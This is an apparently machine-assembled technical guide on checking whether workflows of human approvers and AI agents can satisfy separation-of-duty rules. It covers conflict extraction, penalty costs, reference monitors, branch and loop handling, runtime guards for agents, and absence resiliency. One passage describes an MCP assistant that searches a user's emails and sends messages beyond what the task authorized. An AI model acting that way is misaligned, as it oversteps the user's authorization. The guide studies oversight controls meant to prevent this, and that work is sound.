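Making the workflow smaller is worth trying before a faster method. If a rule binds two steps to the same participant, the analyst can merge them into one step that lists only the participants authorized for both. If no rule connects one part of the workflow to another, the analyst can check the parts separately. Under the three base rules, for instance, the release has three independent parts: request and approve; write, code review and deploy; and the security review.

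### Confirming that a workflow is impossible

A valid assignment is easy to verify by checking it against each rule. An answer of "impossible" deserves more suspicion, because a mistyped authorization list or a rule entered twice with different steps can make a satisfiable workflow look unsatisfiable. The solver's output is the same whether the workflow is really unsatisfiable or the input contains such an error.

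A solver can fail without showing that a workflow is impossible to complete. SAT4J failed on 11 of the 24 workflows with 25 steps that Cohen and colleagues tested, typically because it ran out of memory, but two of those 11 had a valid assignment. A checking program that reported every failure as unsatisfiable would have led an organisation to weaken workable rules in those two cases.

A good test is to solve the problem again with a different solver and a different translation, ideally written by someone who has not seen the first. Running the same solver again on the same translation would repeat any mistake in that translation. The analyst can also remove a rule and confirm that the solver then finds an assignment that makes sense. In the release, removing the last rule should bring back exactly two assignments.

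It is even better to have a reason that a person can check. For a single pattern, Hall's theorem guarantees a short reason. If the groups cannot be matched to participants, some set of groups has fewer candidates between them than there are groups. To show that a whole workflow is unsatisfiable, a program has to give a reason for rejecting each branch of its search, either a broken rule or a shortage of this kind. Many SAT solvers can write out a proof of unsatisfiability for a separate program to check.

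Plain SAT solvers are poorly suited to detecting these shortages. To prove that 11 items do not fit in 10 places, a solver restricted to ordinary logical clauses needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of items. Pseudo-Boolean solvers can reason with sums and have short proofs of the same fact. Karapetyan and colleagues found no difficult matching problems in their experiments, where participants were plentiful. A small team with several agents and only two humans is more likely to have such problems, although they would also involve fewer participants.

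The release has no valid assignment because the request, the approval and the two reviews need four different participants, but the different-model rule leaves only h1, h2 and b1 to do them.

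## Finding the conflicting rules and choosing what to change

When a workflow has no valid assignment, many of its rules may have nothing to do with the problem. The rules that cause it form a conflict set, a group that cannot all be met together, although dropping any one rule would allow the others in the group to be met. In the release example, five of the seven rules form a conflict set. Once the organisation knows which five, it can bring together the teams responsible for them and compare ways to repair the process.

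People should find conflicting rules and choose what to change before the work starts. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, forbids a language model from silently resolving conflicts between agents' constraints at run time. Designers must settle these conflicts in advance with precedence rules, or the system must escalate them. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proves that its run-time checks are sound, but the proof assumes that no rules contradict each other, so someone has to establish that separately.

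### Extracting a conflict set

The simplest method removes rules one at a time:

1. Remove a rule and check whether the remaining rules have a valid assignment.
2. If they have none, leave the rule out for good, because the conflict exists without it.
3. If they have one, put the rule back.
4. Move on to the next rule, until every rule has had a turn.

The remaining rules form a conflict set. The method works because removing a rule can never make a satisfiable workflow unsatisfiable.

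In the release example, the analyst can leave out two of the base rules, which bar the code's writer from reviewing it and from deploying it. Removing any of the other five rules makes the release possible, so the analyst puts each one back. The conflict set is therefore the four added rules and the base rule that bars the requester from giving approval.

Leaving rules out permanently matters when there are several conflict sets. Suppose another team also required the writer to do the security review. Nobody is authorized for both steps, so this rule is a second conflict set by itself. Removing any one of the eight rules would still leave at least one conflict, so a program that always put each rule back before testing the next would find neither set. The method above finds one of them, depending on the order in which it tries the rules. The analyst must then repair that conflict and run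 the method again, because a workflow becomes satisfiable only when at least one rule has been removed from every conflict set.

This takes one check per rule, which is slow if an organisation has hundreds. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) explains a faster method that Ulrich Junker proposed in 2004 and proves that it is correct. QuickXPlain splits the rules into two halves and checks the first half alone. If those rules are already unsatisfiable, it discards the second half. Otherwise it searches the second half while keeping the first half in force, then searches the first half while keeping only the rules it found in the second. By Junker's bound, finding a conflict set of five rules among 200 takes at most about 63 checks. For the release, QuickXPlain would take more checks than removing rules one at a time, because most of the rules belong to the conflict.

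Both methods need only a yes or no from the solver. Many solvers can also report an unsatisfiable core, a list of the rules they used to prove that no valid assignment exists. To get one, the analyst gives each rule a true-or-false switch, tells the solver to assume that every switch is on, and checks which switches the proof used. A core may include unnecessary rules, so the analyst should then test its rules by removing them one at a time, which is much quicker than starting from the full list.

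Rodler's version of QuickXPlain also accepts background rules, which stay in force throughout and never appear in the answer. In the release example, the authorization lists were background rules. If a law required different people to request and approve a release, the analyst could make that a background rule too, and the answer would contain only the four rules the organisation is free to change.

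Treating the authorization lists as constraints that can be dropped, rather than as fixed background, shows where a new authorization might help. If dropping a list means that anyone may do that step, the conflict set grows to include five lists as well as the five rules. The deploy list is the only one not in the set, so allowing more participants to deploy code cannot repair the release.

### Why no single rule is at fault

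The table shows what happens if the organisation drops one rule from the conflict set and keeps the other six rules of the release.

| Rule dropped | Valid assignments | What then happens in every release |
|---|---|---|
| The requester does not approve | 2 | h1 approves a release that h1 requested |
| The code reviewer runs on a different model from the writer | 4 | An agent on model A reviews code from model A |
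| The two reviewers differ | 4 | b1 does both reviews |
| The approver differs from the security reviewer | 2 | h2 approves a change that h2 reviewed |
| The requester differs from the security reviewer | 2 | h2 reviews the security of a change that h2 requested |

Any of the five rules would have made the release impossible if the organisation had adopted it last, so withdrawing any one of them would make the release possible. Withdrawing the most recent rule leaves fewer valid assignments than withdrawing at least one of the others.

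The number of valid assignments is a poor guide to which rule to drop. Dropping the rule about separate reviews leaves four, twice as many as dropping the rule about requesters and security reviewers. But in all four, b1 does both reviews, so no human checks security.

### Repairs that keep every rule

An organisation can also keep all seven rules and change who may do what.

| Change | Valid assignments | Who does the reviews |
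|---|---|---|
| Add h1 to the security review list | 0 | Nobody can complete the release |
| Add h1 to the code review list | 4 | h1 reviews the code and b1 reviews security |
| Add a1 to the security review list | 4 | b1 reviews the code and a1 reviews security |
| Add b2, a second agent on model B, to both review lists | 8 | b1 and b2 do one review each |
| Add h3, a third human, to the request and approve lists | 4 | b1 reviews the code and h2 reviews security |

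Adding h1 to the security review list, where h2 is the only human, would not help, because the request, the security review and the approval would still need three different humans.

Widening a list can also remove a protection that nobody wrote down. None of the seven rules forbids the writer to do the security review, because the lists already made that impossible. Once a1 is on the security review list, two of the four valid assignments have a1 reviewing the security of its own code. A new rule could exclude those two and leave the other two. Similarly, if h1 reviews the code, h1 must also request or approve the same release.

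Adding b2 is probably the easiest repair, since it requires only another copy of an existing agent with its own credentials. It satisfies every rule as written and still protects against a break-in that compromises a single reviewer. However, both reviews now come from model B, so the second is likely to miss many of the same problems as the first. Adding b2 also ends human security review, even though h2 stays on the list, because if h2 reviewed security, only h1 would be left to request and approve.

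Agent c1, running on a third model, would also give eight valid assignments if it could do both reviews, but the two reviewers would run on different models. To prevent a later return to two copies of model B, the organisation could add a class constraint requiring the reviewers' models to differ, which would rule out b2 as a solution.

Adding h3 keeps more of what the rules were meant to protect, because one human still reviews security, another requests the change and a third approves it. But every release then takes three people's time, and h2 remains the only possible security reviewer. Authorizing h3 for security reviews as well would double the number of valid assignments to eight. Adding both b2 and an h3 who can only request and approve changes would give 32 valid assignments, some with a human security reviewer and some without.

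Merging steps can have the same effect as dropping a rule. If the organisation combines the two reviews into one step, only b1 is authorized to do both, and the release has the same four assignments as it would without the rule about separate reviews. Merging may still be sensible if one thorough review is better than two superficial ones, but the organisation should recognise that it has given up the second check.

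Reordering the steps doesn't help by itself, because none of the seven rules depends on the order of the steps. A new order could help only if it made a rule or a step unnecessary.

Relaxing a rule is usually better than deleting it. The organisation could relax the different-model rule by requiring at least one of the two reviewers to run on a different model from the writer. This leaves the same four valid assignments as dropping the rule, because b1 does the security review in all of them. But if someone later adds a1 and a2 to the security review list, the relaxed rule will still prevent model A from writing the code and doing both reviews.

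### The fewest participants needed

Before adding anyone, it helps to know whether the organisation lacks participants or only authorizations. To find out, Crampton and colleagues combine their test in which every participant may do every step with a binary search for the smallest team that can complete the workflow. The analyst caps the number of participants, then lowers the cap if the workflow is satisfiable and raises it otherwise. This takes about log₂ k checks for k steps.

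For the release, the smallest cap that works is three, so three participants could satisfy all seven rules if any of them could do any step and they did not all run on the same model. The organisation has five participants, so the authorization lists are what block the release. It should be careful about widening them, because they also keep agents from approving releases. With the existing lists, adding either b2 or h3 makes the release possible, but every release then involves all six participants.

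*The Bi-Objective Workflow Satisfiability Problem and Workflow Resiliency* extends this search to participants with different costs, such as salaries or training. It finds the cheapest group that can complete the workflow, counting each participant's cost once however many steps they do. The paper mentions cost-cutting as one reason to do this, and says that using fewer participants can sometimes increase security. With oversight rules, however, using fewer participants often reduces security. Chen and colleagues measured protection by the size of the smallest group that can bring about an outcome, so an organisation that minimises this number may remove the checks it wanted.

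### Putting a cost on each violation

If no repair is clearly best, an analyst can give each violation a cost and ask a program for the assignment with the lowest total. This is the valued workflow satisfiability problem. For an assignment π, the total is

w(π) = w_C(π) + w_A(π),

where w_C adds up the costs of the constraints that π breaks and w_A adds up the costs of giving steps to participants who are not authorized for them. A valid assignment costs zero. When there is none, the program returns the "least bad" assignment instead of reporting failure.

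Suppose the organisation chooses these costs for the release:

| Violation | Cost |
|---|---|
| The writer and the code reviewer run on the same model | 2 |
| One participant does both reviews | 4 |
| The requester does the security review | 5 |
| The security reviewer approves | 6 |
| Any of the three base rules is broken | 10 each |
| h1 reviews the code without authorization | 3 |
| Any other unauthorized assignment | 20 per step |

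The lowest total penalty is 2, which comes from breaking only the different-model rule. If the organisation raised the penalty for that violation from 2 to 4, the best assignment would have h1 review the code, for a total of 3. For a workflow this small, a program can calculate the total for all 5^6 = 15,625 ways to assign six steps to five participants.

Larger workflows need a better method. When all the constraints are user-independent, a program can calculate the constraint cost once for each pattern, then find the participants with the lowest authorization cost using the Hungarian method, a standard algorithm for lowest-cost matchings. For k steps, this takes time 2^(k log k), ignoring polynomial factors, which is the same bound as for deciding whether a valid assignment exists.

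A least bad assignment lets the organisation complete one release, but it doesn't repair an unsatisfiable workflow, which will have the same problem every time. The bi-objective paper contrasts its approach with earlier work by Basin, Burri and Karjoth, who assigned costs to changes in the authorization policy and looked for the lowest-cost change. The two kinds of cost are hard to compare because the organisation trains h3 once but accepts the risk of a weaker code review at every release.

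### Keeping two kinds of cost apart

Adding the two costs together hides how much comes from violating constraints and how much from violating authorizations. The bi-objective paper treats w_C and w_A as separate objectives because managers can often change authorization lists at their own discretion, while a law may require some of the constraints. An assignment is Pareto optimal if no other assignment is at least as good on both costs and better on one. The Pareto front contains one assignment for each Pareto optimal pair of costs.

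With the costs above, the release has two points on its front. One breaks the different-model rule, with a constraint cost of 2 and an authorization cost of 0. The other has h1 review the code, with a constraint cost of 0 and an authorization cost of 3. A manager can choose between them without deciding how much weight to give each cost. An organisation that refuses to break any constraint can cap the constraint cost at zero, which leaves only the review by h1.

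Long fronts are less helpful. The paper proves that in some workflows every pattern gives a different point on the front, so such a workflow with six steps would have 203 options. Capping both costs shortens the list by removing options that nobody would accept.

The paper tested two ways to compute the front. Pattern Branch and Bound adds one step at a time to a partial pattern, much as Pattern Backtracking does. Adding a step never lowers the costs, so it abandons a partial pattern once its cost exceeds a cap, or once a completed assignment is at least as good on both costs. The other method used CPLEX, a commercial solver for mixed integer programming, which minimises a sum subject to linear constraints. CPLEX returns only one answer at a time, so a control program first found the two ends of the front and then searched between them.

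The researchers ran both methods on 100 random workflows of each kind, with about ten times as many participants as steps. Pattern Branch and Bound was several orders of magnitude faster on most workflows, and tight caps made it even faster. When few participants were authorized for each step, CPLEX's running time grew more slowly with the number of steps than Pattern Branch and Bound's did, so CPLEX could be the better choice for long workflows of that kind.

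### Redesigning the authorization lists

The methods so far choose one participant for each step. Bergé, Crampton and colleagues (2016), in *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem*, look instead for a set of authorization lists. The organisation supplies a set of constraints and the widest lists it would accept. A solution must stay within those lists, leave at least one name for each step, and satisfy every constraint. If each step may have only one name, this is the ordinary workflow satisfiability problem.

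The constraints can also apply to the lists of authorized participants. A strict separation rule, known as static separation of duty, requires the lists for two steps to have no names in common. No combination of authorized participants can then break the rule, so nobody has to check each release separately. However, strict lists are less flexible. If the organisation adds b2 to the release and applies all seven rules strictly to the lists, the largest lists that satisfy the rules have one name each. Ordinary separation rules would let h1 and h2 take turns requesting and approving, but strict lists limit each of them to one of those steps.

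Strict lists can't make an unsatisfiable workflow satisfiable. Bergé and colleagues prove that if lists satisfy a set of strict separation rules, picking any one name from each list gives a valid assignment. So an organisation with no valid assignment under those rules has no valid lists either, and must first accept a wider range of assignments.

There are many more possible sets of lists than assignments, up to 2^(nk) for n participants and k steps. The problem is still fixed-parameter tractable for common user-independent constraints. Participants with identical authorizations are interchangeable, so a program can consider only a limited number of each kind.

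In *Valued Authorization Policy Existence Problem*, Crampton, Eiben and colleagues (2021) add penalties so that a program always returns a set of authorization lists. They suggest that an administrator could adopt the result or use it as a starting point for revising the rules. In their experiments, they looked for lists that respected separation rules and existing authorizations, included spare people for each step, and involved few people in total. They gave the solver CPLEX two versions of the problem, one with a variable for each pair of person and step, and the other with a variable for each person and each set of steps that the person might be authorized for.

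The form based on sets of steps was usually much faster, although it needs 2^k variables per participant for k steps. With the number of steps fixed, its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of participants. The simpler form was faster only in some extreme cases, such as when violations were penalized so heavily that few possibilities were worth considering.

### Where the costs come from

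None of these methods determines how large the penalty for a violation should be. The bi-objective paper suggests basing penalties on estimates of risk. In its purchasing example, the penalty for breaking a separation rule is ten times that for breaking a binding rule, though the paper notes that binding rules might carry the larger penalty in another workflow. For the experiments, the researchers instead tuned the penalties to make the test workflows hard to solve.

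The recommendation depends largely on the penalty assigned to breaking each rule. In the 2021 experiments, breaking a separation rule carried ten times the penalty of an unauthorized assignment. The solutions kept almost every separation rule and often broke authorizations, which Crampton and colleagues attribute to the tenfold difference. An analyst should therefore vary the penalties within a plausible range and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does, as it did for the release when one penalty rose from 2 to 4, the result depends on disputed priorities, which the people responsible for the rules still have to settle.

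Adding penalties together can also let minor violations outweigh a safety rule. If breaking the safety rule carries a penalty of 10, a program will break it to avoid six minor violations with penalties of 2 each. The total leaves out any extra harm from violations that make each other worse. It may be tolerable to let one participant do both reviews, or to let the writer's model review the code, but allowing both exceptions could leave one model to check all its own work. A designer can set a higher penalty for such combinations, but must first think of them.

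Some rules should therefore never be broken, even if the task can't be completed otherwise. One way to protect them is to give each a penalty larger than all the other possible penalties combined. The bi-objective paper's experiments do something similar, with a penalty of 1,000,000 for breaking a separation rule. But if every possible assignment breaks a protected rule, a program that minimises the total penalty will still return one, and a hurried reader might take it as a recommendation. It is safer to make these rules absolute, so that the program reports that no acceptable assignment exists.

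Capping the constraint cost at zero does not protect every safety rule, because some of the most important ones are authorization lists. In the release, only the authorization list for the approve step guarantees that a human agrees to the change. Suppose someone sets the cost of letting b1 approve at 1, because b1 has already reviewed the code. In the lowest-cost assignment, h1 then requests the change, h2 reviews its security and b1 approves it. This assignment breaks none of the seven constraints, but it removes human approval from every release. An organisation should decide which authorizations are fixed before it puts a cost on any of the others.

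### An acceptance test for a new rule

Most of this work is easier before a rule takes effect, when nobody is waiting for a release. An organisation can require every proposed rule to pass a test:

1. The team proposing the rule writes it in exact notation and confirms that the formula matches its purpose.
2. An analyst lists every workflow that contains the steps it covers, including each branch.
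3. A program checks each of them with the new rule and all the existing ones in force.
4. If a workflow becomes unsatisfiable, the program extracts a conflict set, and the teams responsible for those rules choose a repair together.
5. The analyst checks the repaired workflows again, and confirms that the repair has not removed a protection that another rule or list provided.

The organisation should also run the check when it removes someone from an authorization list, because that has the same effect as adding a rule. With the kinds of rule in the release, relaxing a rule or adding a participant cannot make a workflow unsatisfiable, but it can weaken a protection, so the last step still applies.

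The program should list the assignments that remain, as well as report pass or fail. For the release, a pass-or-fail test would not have failed until the fourth added rule. After the third, the teams could have seen from the list that only two assignments remained, both with h2 as requester and security reviewer.

For workflows with many branches, *Bounded and Approximate Strong Satisfiability in Workflows* proposes two weaker standards. One requires every possible set of steps to have an assignment within a fixed budget. The other accepts a workflow if a large enough fraction of the possible sets of steps, such as 99%, have a valid assignment. The second standard is risky for oversight rules because it ignores how often each branch occurs and how much it matters. The remaining 1% might be the sensitive changes that need a security review. An organisation should at least require every branch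 with serious consequences to have a valid assignment.

Existing tools can find some of these conflicts. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, open-sourced Cedar Analysis in June 2025. It can check whether access policies written in the Cedar language conflict, or whether a new one would accidentally deny all access. For agents, AWS offers a service that turns plain-English rules into Cedar policies and uses automated reasoning to flag any that are too restrictive or have conditions that can never be met. These checks cover whether a policy allows particular requests. Checking each step of the release separately would find nothing wrong, so the organisation still needs to check the whole assignment.

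After a rule passes the check, a trial can reveal what the model left out, such as a step nobody listed. The AWS service has a mode that evaluates each request against the policies and logs the decision without enforcing it. Running a new rule this way for a few weeks would show which real tasks it would have blocked. The log can't replace the check because it covers only the tasks that occurred during the trial.

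## Keeping a running task from getting stuck

A workflow that has a valid assignment can still fail partway through. Before the organisation added its last rule, the release had two valid assignments, both with h2 making the request. But the authorization list also lets h1 make requests. If h1 does, a1 can write the code, b1 can review it and h2 can review its security without breaking any rule. Nobody can then approve the release, which is the fifth step, because h1 requested it and h2 did the security review. Choosing h1 as requester makes approval impossible from the start, but nobody would notice until three other participants had done their work.

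### Looking ahead before granting a step

Crampton (2005), in *A Reference Monitor for Workflow Systems with Constrained Task Execution*, describes a way to prevent this. A reference monitor is a program that must approve every request to do a step. It can ask up to three questions:

1. Is the participant authorized for the step?
2. Does the participant satisfy the constraints, given who did the earlier steps?
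3. If the participant does the step, is there still a way to finish the workflow?

A monitor that checks only the first two questions will let h1 make the request. To answer the third question, the monitor restricts each finished step to whoever did it and the requested step to whoever is asking to do it, then looks for a valid assignment. If there is none, it refuses the step.

The table shows its decisions for the release under the first six rules, supposing that the two reviews can happen in either order.

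| Who asks to do what | Breaks a rule so far? | Valid assignments left if granted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, request | No | 0 | Refuse |
| h2, request | No | 2 | Grant |
| a1, write | No | 1 | Grant |
| b1, security review | No | 0 | Refuse |
| b1, code review | No | 1 | Grant |

The monitor blocks b1 from doing the security review because b1 is the only agent allowed to review a1's code, and the same agent may not do both reviews.

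This check is enough to keep a task from getting stuck as long as the rules and lists stay the same and the participants are available. Whenever the monitor grants a step, at least one valid assignment remains, with a participant for every later step, so the monitor will grant those steps too. If an administrator takes someone off a list, the monitor should recheck every running task. It must also handle requests one at a time, because two steps that are safe separately may not be safe together.

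Such a refusal can be puzzling, since h1 is on the list and has broken no rule. The monitor should therefore explain that nobody could approve the release. Here the refusal is also permanent, so taking h1 off the request list would be clearer. Of the 13 entries on the release's authorization lists, five appear in no valid assignment. If the organisation deleted all five, the first two questions would be enough.

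Deleting entries doesn't always keep a task from getting stuck. Suppose the organisation adds b2, a second agent on model B, to both review lists. The six rules then allow 12 valid assignments. Some have h1 making the request and others have h2 reviewing security, but none has both. Deleting either entry would rule out valid assignments, so the monitor has to decide based on what has already happened. Once h1 has made a request, the monitor will block h2 from reviewing security and leave that review to an AI agent. The monitor only ensures that the task can finish, so an organisation that wants a human to review security needs a rule that requires it.

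Crampton answers the third question with a fast algorithm that compares two steps at a time. Its running time grows with the square of the number of steps and, at worst, the fourth power of the number of participants. But this comparison can miss a shortage of people. The algorithm accepts Ana and Ben's original policy because two people can always fill any two of the three steps. It also accepts the release under all seven rules, which has no valid assignment, if it takes the steps in their usual order. A monitor should therefore use an exact solver, which takes negligible time on workflows of this size.

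### Monitors computed in advance

The alternative is to do the search before any task starts, but listing every valid assignment quickly becomes impractical as the number of people grows. For one five-step workflow, Crampton counted 10 valid assignments with four people and 1,271,616 with 32.

*Automated Synthesis of Run-time Monitors to Enforce Authorization Policies in Business Processes* (Bertolissi, dos Santos and Ranise, 2015) avoids such lists by using variables instead of names. A model checker, a program that explores the states a system can be in, works backwards from the finished workflow to find every state from which the workflow can still finish. The main example is a business trip with five steps and five separation rules. Just before the last step, for instance, the workflow can finish only if someone authorized to validate the trip has booked neither the car nor the hotel.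 The search produces 26 such conditions, which hold for any number of people.

A second program translates the conditions into Datalog, a database query language built from if-then rules. This produces a monitor that checks whether a given person may do a given step. Because the authorization lists are separate from the conditions, an administrator can change the lists without repeating the search. Dos Santos, Ranise and colleagues use this separation in *Automatically Finding Execution Scenarios to Deploy Security-Sensitive Workflows* to test whether an organisation's staff could run a workflow from a shared library.

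On a 2014 laptop, the monitor answered requests in a median time of under a second for workflows of up to 200 steps and about 1.6 seconds for 200 to 500 steps. Preparing the monitor took a few seconds for workflows of up to five steps, about a minute for six, and two and a half hours for seven. To reach 500 steps, Bertolissi and colleagues divided each workflow into parts of five steps, computed a monitor for each part and joined the results. They prepared a monitor for a ten-step hospital drug-dispensing process in about 15 seconds by splitting the process into two parts.

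Dividing the workflow seems to weaken the guarantee. The correctness proof is for a monitor computed from a whole workflow, and a monitor for one part doesn't consider who is authorized in the next. If an analyst split the release after the code review, the monitor for the first part would let h1 make the request. For a workflow this small, it is simpler and safer to solve the remaining steps again at each request. A precomputed monitor may suit an organisation that wants to run the check inside a database, since the Datalog rules can be translated into database queries.

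### Branches

Suppose now that only sensitive changes need a security review, and that the organisation decides after the code review which changes are sensitive. Under the six rules, routine changes have four valid assignments and sensitive ones have two. If h1 asks to make the request, a monitor that looks for any way to finish will find one where the change is routine and h2 approves it. The task will then get stuck if the change turns out to be sensitive.

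*Obstruction-Free Authorization Enforcement* (Basin, Burri and Karjoth, 2011) uses "obstruction" for any point where the workflow allows a step to come next but nobody can do it without breaking a rule. A task can therefore be obstructed even if it can still finish. In the paper's smallest example, the first step leads to either of two others. If the wrong person does the first step, nobody can do one of the two, and the task can finish only through the other. The choice of person then determines which step comes next, even though the business meant to decide that on other grounds.

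Enforcement is obstruction-free if it grants a step only when every branch can still be completed. In the release, such enforcement would never let h1 make the request, even for changes that turn out to be routine. Basin and colleagues accept this restriction because they assume that being able to complete every branch matters more than leaving the choice of participant free. The organisation could avoid the restriction by deciding whether a change is sensitive before anyone makes the request.

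An organisation that checks each branch separately may miss the problem. A workflow is strongly satisfiable if every set of steps that could occur has a valid assignment. The release meets this standard, but the assignment can differ between branches, and someone has to make the request before anyone knows which branch applies. Suppose h1 stopped approving routine changes, leaving h2 as the only approver. Routine changes would then need h1 as the requester, while sensitive ones would still need h2. The workflow would remain strongly satisfiable, but whoever made the request would rule out one branch. No monitor could prevent that, so the organisation would have to change the process.

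Deciding whether a policy has any obstruction-free enforcement is NP-hard, again because the problem includes graph colouring. Basin and colleagues' exact method tests every possible restriction of the policy, which takes time doubly exponential in the number of participants and constraints. They therefore propose an approximation that looks for a single assignment satisfying every rule in all branches. It may miss solutions in which the choice of participant depends on earlier events, but any assignment it finds is safe to use. The approximation covers only authorization lists, separation and binding, so the analyst must first account for the different-model rule by removing a1 and a2 from the code review list. The approximation then finds an assignment for the release in which h2 always requests and h1 always approves.

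The approximation can still take exponential time, but there is also a quick test that only requires counting. For each step, the analyst counts the other steps that must have a different participant, treating steps bound to the same participant as one. If the largest count is smaller than the number of names on the shortest authorization list, a safe assignment exists. The test works well in a large organisation with evenly spread authorizations, but small teams will often fail it. The release fails the test because b1 is the only possible code reviewer and must differ from both the writer and the security reviewer.

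For a workflow as small as the release, a program can find exactly which states are safe by working backwards from the end. A state is safe if, for every step that could come next, some participant can do that step and leave the workflow in another safe state. The monitor then allows only steps that lead to safe states.

### Loops

When a step can repeat, the organisation has to decide which repetitions a rule covers. If the rule separating writing from deployment covers every round, nobody can deploy a release that a1 wrote and a2 revised. A monitor that looks ahead would block a2 from writing the revision and leave it to a1, so that a2 can still deploy.

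Basin and colleagues let the designer use a release point to limit a rule to part of a loop. Once a task reaches a release point, the rule no longer depends on who did the earlier steps. With a release point before each round of writing, a2 could write the revision and a1 could deploy it, even though the revision might still contain some of a1's original code. The position of the release point affects how much the rule protects. In Basin and colleagues' example of one loop inside another, the same separation rule covers the whole task, one round of the outer loop, or only the last repetition of the inner loop, depending on where the release point is.

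In a 2005 paper, Crampton instead gives each step a minimum and maximum number of repetitions. The monitor checks that there are enough participants for the minimum, and each constraint applies to every repetition. Crampton notes a drawback in a purchasing example where goods arrive in several deliveries. The model cannot require a more senior person to countersign each delivery note separately, because whoever countersigns must be senior to everyone who signed any of the notes.

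Release points can also make rules depend on which branch a run takes. *Bounded and Approximate Strong Satisfiability in Workflows* describes a workflow in which two steps need the same participant under one condition and different participants otherwise. The designer writes both rules and places a release point in each branch to switch off the rule that does not apply. With k steps, r release points and b branchings, a program can list the distinct kinds of run in time 2^b × r! × (r + 1)^k, apart from polynomial factors. For six steps, one branching and one release point, this expression equals only 128. The method does not accept loops, so the analyst must first write out each repetition as separate steps.

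### Agents that plan as they go

Every check described so far depends on knowing which steps could still come, but many agents choose their steps as they go. Several papers from 2026 propose ways to control such agents, but none guarantees that a task can finish.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, define a rule as a function of the agent's identity, its path so far, the action it proposes and a shared record of what other agents have done. Such a rule can catch violations that no single action reveals. For example, reading a confidential database may be harmless, as may sending an email outside the company, but doing one after the other could leak data. Each rule gives the probability that the proposed action would violate it. If rule j gives the probability π_j, the combined score is

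v = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j),

so two rules that give 0.2 and 0.5 produce a score of 0.6. The organisation tries to get as much value as it can from its agents' tasks while keeping expected violations within a budget.

This objective rewards finishing tasks, since blocking all of them would prevent every violation but produce nothing of value. But it concerns the average over many tasks, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular task will finish. The paper's example rules also depend only on the past and the proposed action, and such rules would not stop h1 from making the request. An organisation could add Crampton's third question as a rule that gives a probability of 1 whenever no valid assignment remains, but this would still require a list of the remaining steps. Kaptein and colleagues present a conceptual framework and report no experiments.

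Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*, address a problem they call authorization drift. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to tools.) In their example, a user asks an assistant to find free times in a calendar. The assistant then searches the user's emails and sends a message to reschedule a meeting. It has permission to use each tool, but the user did not authorize those actions for this task. The proposed guard records what the task still permits after each accepted action. It allows the next action only if the recorded permissions cover it, and those permissions can narrow but never widen.

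Zhang and colleagues tested the guard on 1,248 constructed workflows, 1,008 of which contained an action it should block. It missed none of them, while the best simpler method missed 509. Because they built the workflows around the same kinds of rule that the guard enforces, this mainly shows that the guard works as designed. In a harder test, a language model with no information about the guard wrote the plans. The guard blocked 207 of the 223 forbidden actions it encountered (92.8%), compared with 68.8% for the best alternative, and it blocked no permitted actions.

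The guard prevents an agent from exceeding its authority, but nothing checks whether the remaining authority is enough to finish the task. The prototype can itself leave a task stuck, because it blocks any action that uses verified results from more than one earlier step. For example, it would stop an agent from combining the code review and the security review into one report for the approver.

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) comes closest to helping agents finish their tasks. The system converts a written policy into a graph of required steps, and its designers check in advance that those steps are reachable. Each time a user sends a message, a second language model locates the conversation in the graph and gives the agent the next requirement to meet. Kang and colleagues tested the system on simulated customer service, using GPT 5.4 as both the agent and the second model. The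 table gives the share of tasks the agent completed correctly in all four attempts.

| Type of service | No guide | Guard that checks only actions that change data | Guide that tracks the whole workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

Telecom gained the most because its policy depends most on doing steps in order. A guard that acts only when the agent tries to change an account can block the change, but by then the agent may have skipped several diagnostic steps. In a smaller telecom test of 40 tasks, the full system succeeded on 67.5%. Success fell to 32.5% when the agent had the graph but no separate guide, and to 35.0% when the guide had the original policy text instead of the graph.

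The guide's instructions are only advice. The system stops the first unauthorized change after each user message and explains what is missing, but if the agent immediately tries again, the change goes through. A route through the graph shows that the steps connect, but not that the organisation has enough different participants to carry them out.

An organisation can still get a limited guarantee if it fixes the consequential steps and leaves only the rest to the agent. The monitor then checks the fixed steps and treats any addition to them as a new request. Suppose that, after b1's code review, a1 discovers that the release also needs a change to a customer database. Policy requires such changes to be authorised by a human who is neither the release's approver nor its security reviewer. Since h1 must approve the release and h2 must review its security, nobody is left to authorise the database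 change. The monitor rejects the new plan before either human has spent time on a review, and the team can look for a third person or leave the database change out. No check could have found this problem when h2 made the request, because the extra step was not yet in the plan. But the monitor can ensure that, when the agent adopts a plan, there is a permitted way to finish it.

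## Planning for absent and overloaded approvers

A monitor that looks ahead cannot guarantee that a task will finish unless its participants stay available. The release repaired with b2, the second agent on model B, needs all six participants. If h2 falls ill after h1 has made a request, nobody can approve it, even though the monitor correctly allowed the request.

### Three levels of resiliency

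Wang and Li treat absence as a game. One player assigns a participant to one step in each round, while an opponent removes participants at the worst possible moments. A workflow is resilient to t absences if the first player can always finish. The three levels differ in when the opponent may act:

- Static resiliency: up to t participants are missing before the task starts, and nobody leaves or returns after that. This suits a task that takes minutes.
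- Decremental resiliency: participants may also leave during the task, up to t in total, and they don't come back. This suits a task that takes a day.
- Dynamic resiliency: up to t participants may be missing at each step, and some may return as others leave. This suits a task that takes several days.

Dynamic resiliency implies decremental resiliency, which implies static resiliency, but neither implication works in reverse. In Wang and Li's example, a workflow has two steps that must be done by different people. Alice or Bob may do the first, and Alice or Carl the second. If Alice does the first step and Carl then leaves, nobody can do the second. Having Bob do the first step avoids this, so the workflow is decrementally resilient to one absence. It is not dynamically resilient, because if Bob is away for the first step, Alice must do it, and if Carl is then away for the second, nobody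 can do that step.

A binding rule, which requires the same person to do two steps, shows how static and decremental resiliency differ. If two people may do both steps, the task can still be completed when either is absent from the start. But if whoever did the first step leaves before the second, nobody can finish the task, however many people the organisation employs. Wang and Li suggest avoiding such rules where resiliency matters, or letting someone else act for the absent person.

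The release can still go ahead when any one participant is absent if the organisation adds two more participants to the repaired version: h3, a human who may request and approve, and a3, a third agent on model A that may write and deploy.

| Absent | Valid assignments left |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 96 |
| Any one human | 24 |
| a1, a2 or a3 | 32 |
| b1 or b2 | 12 |

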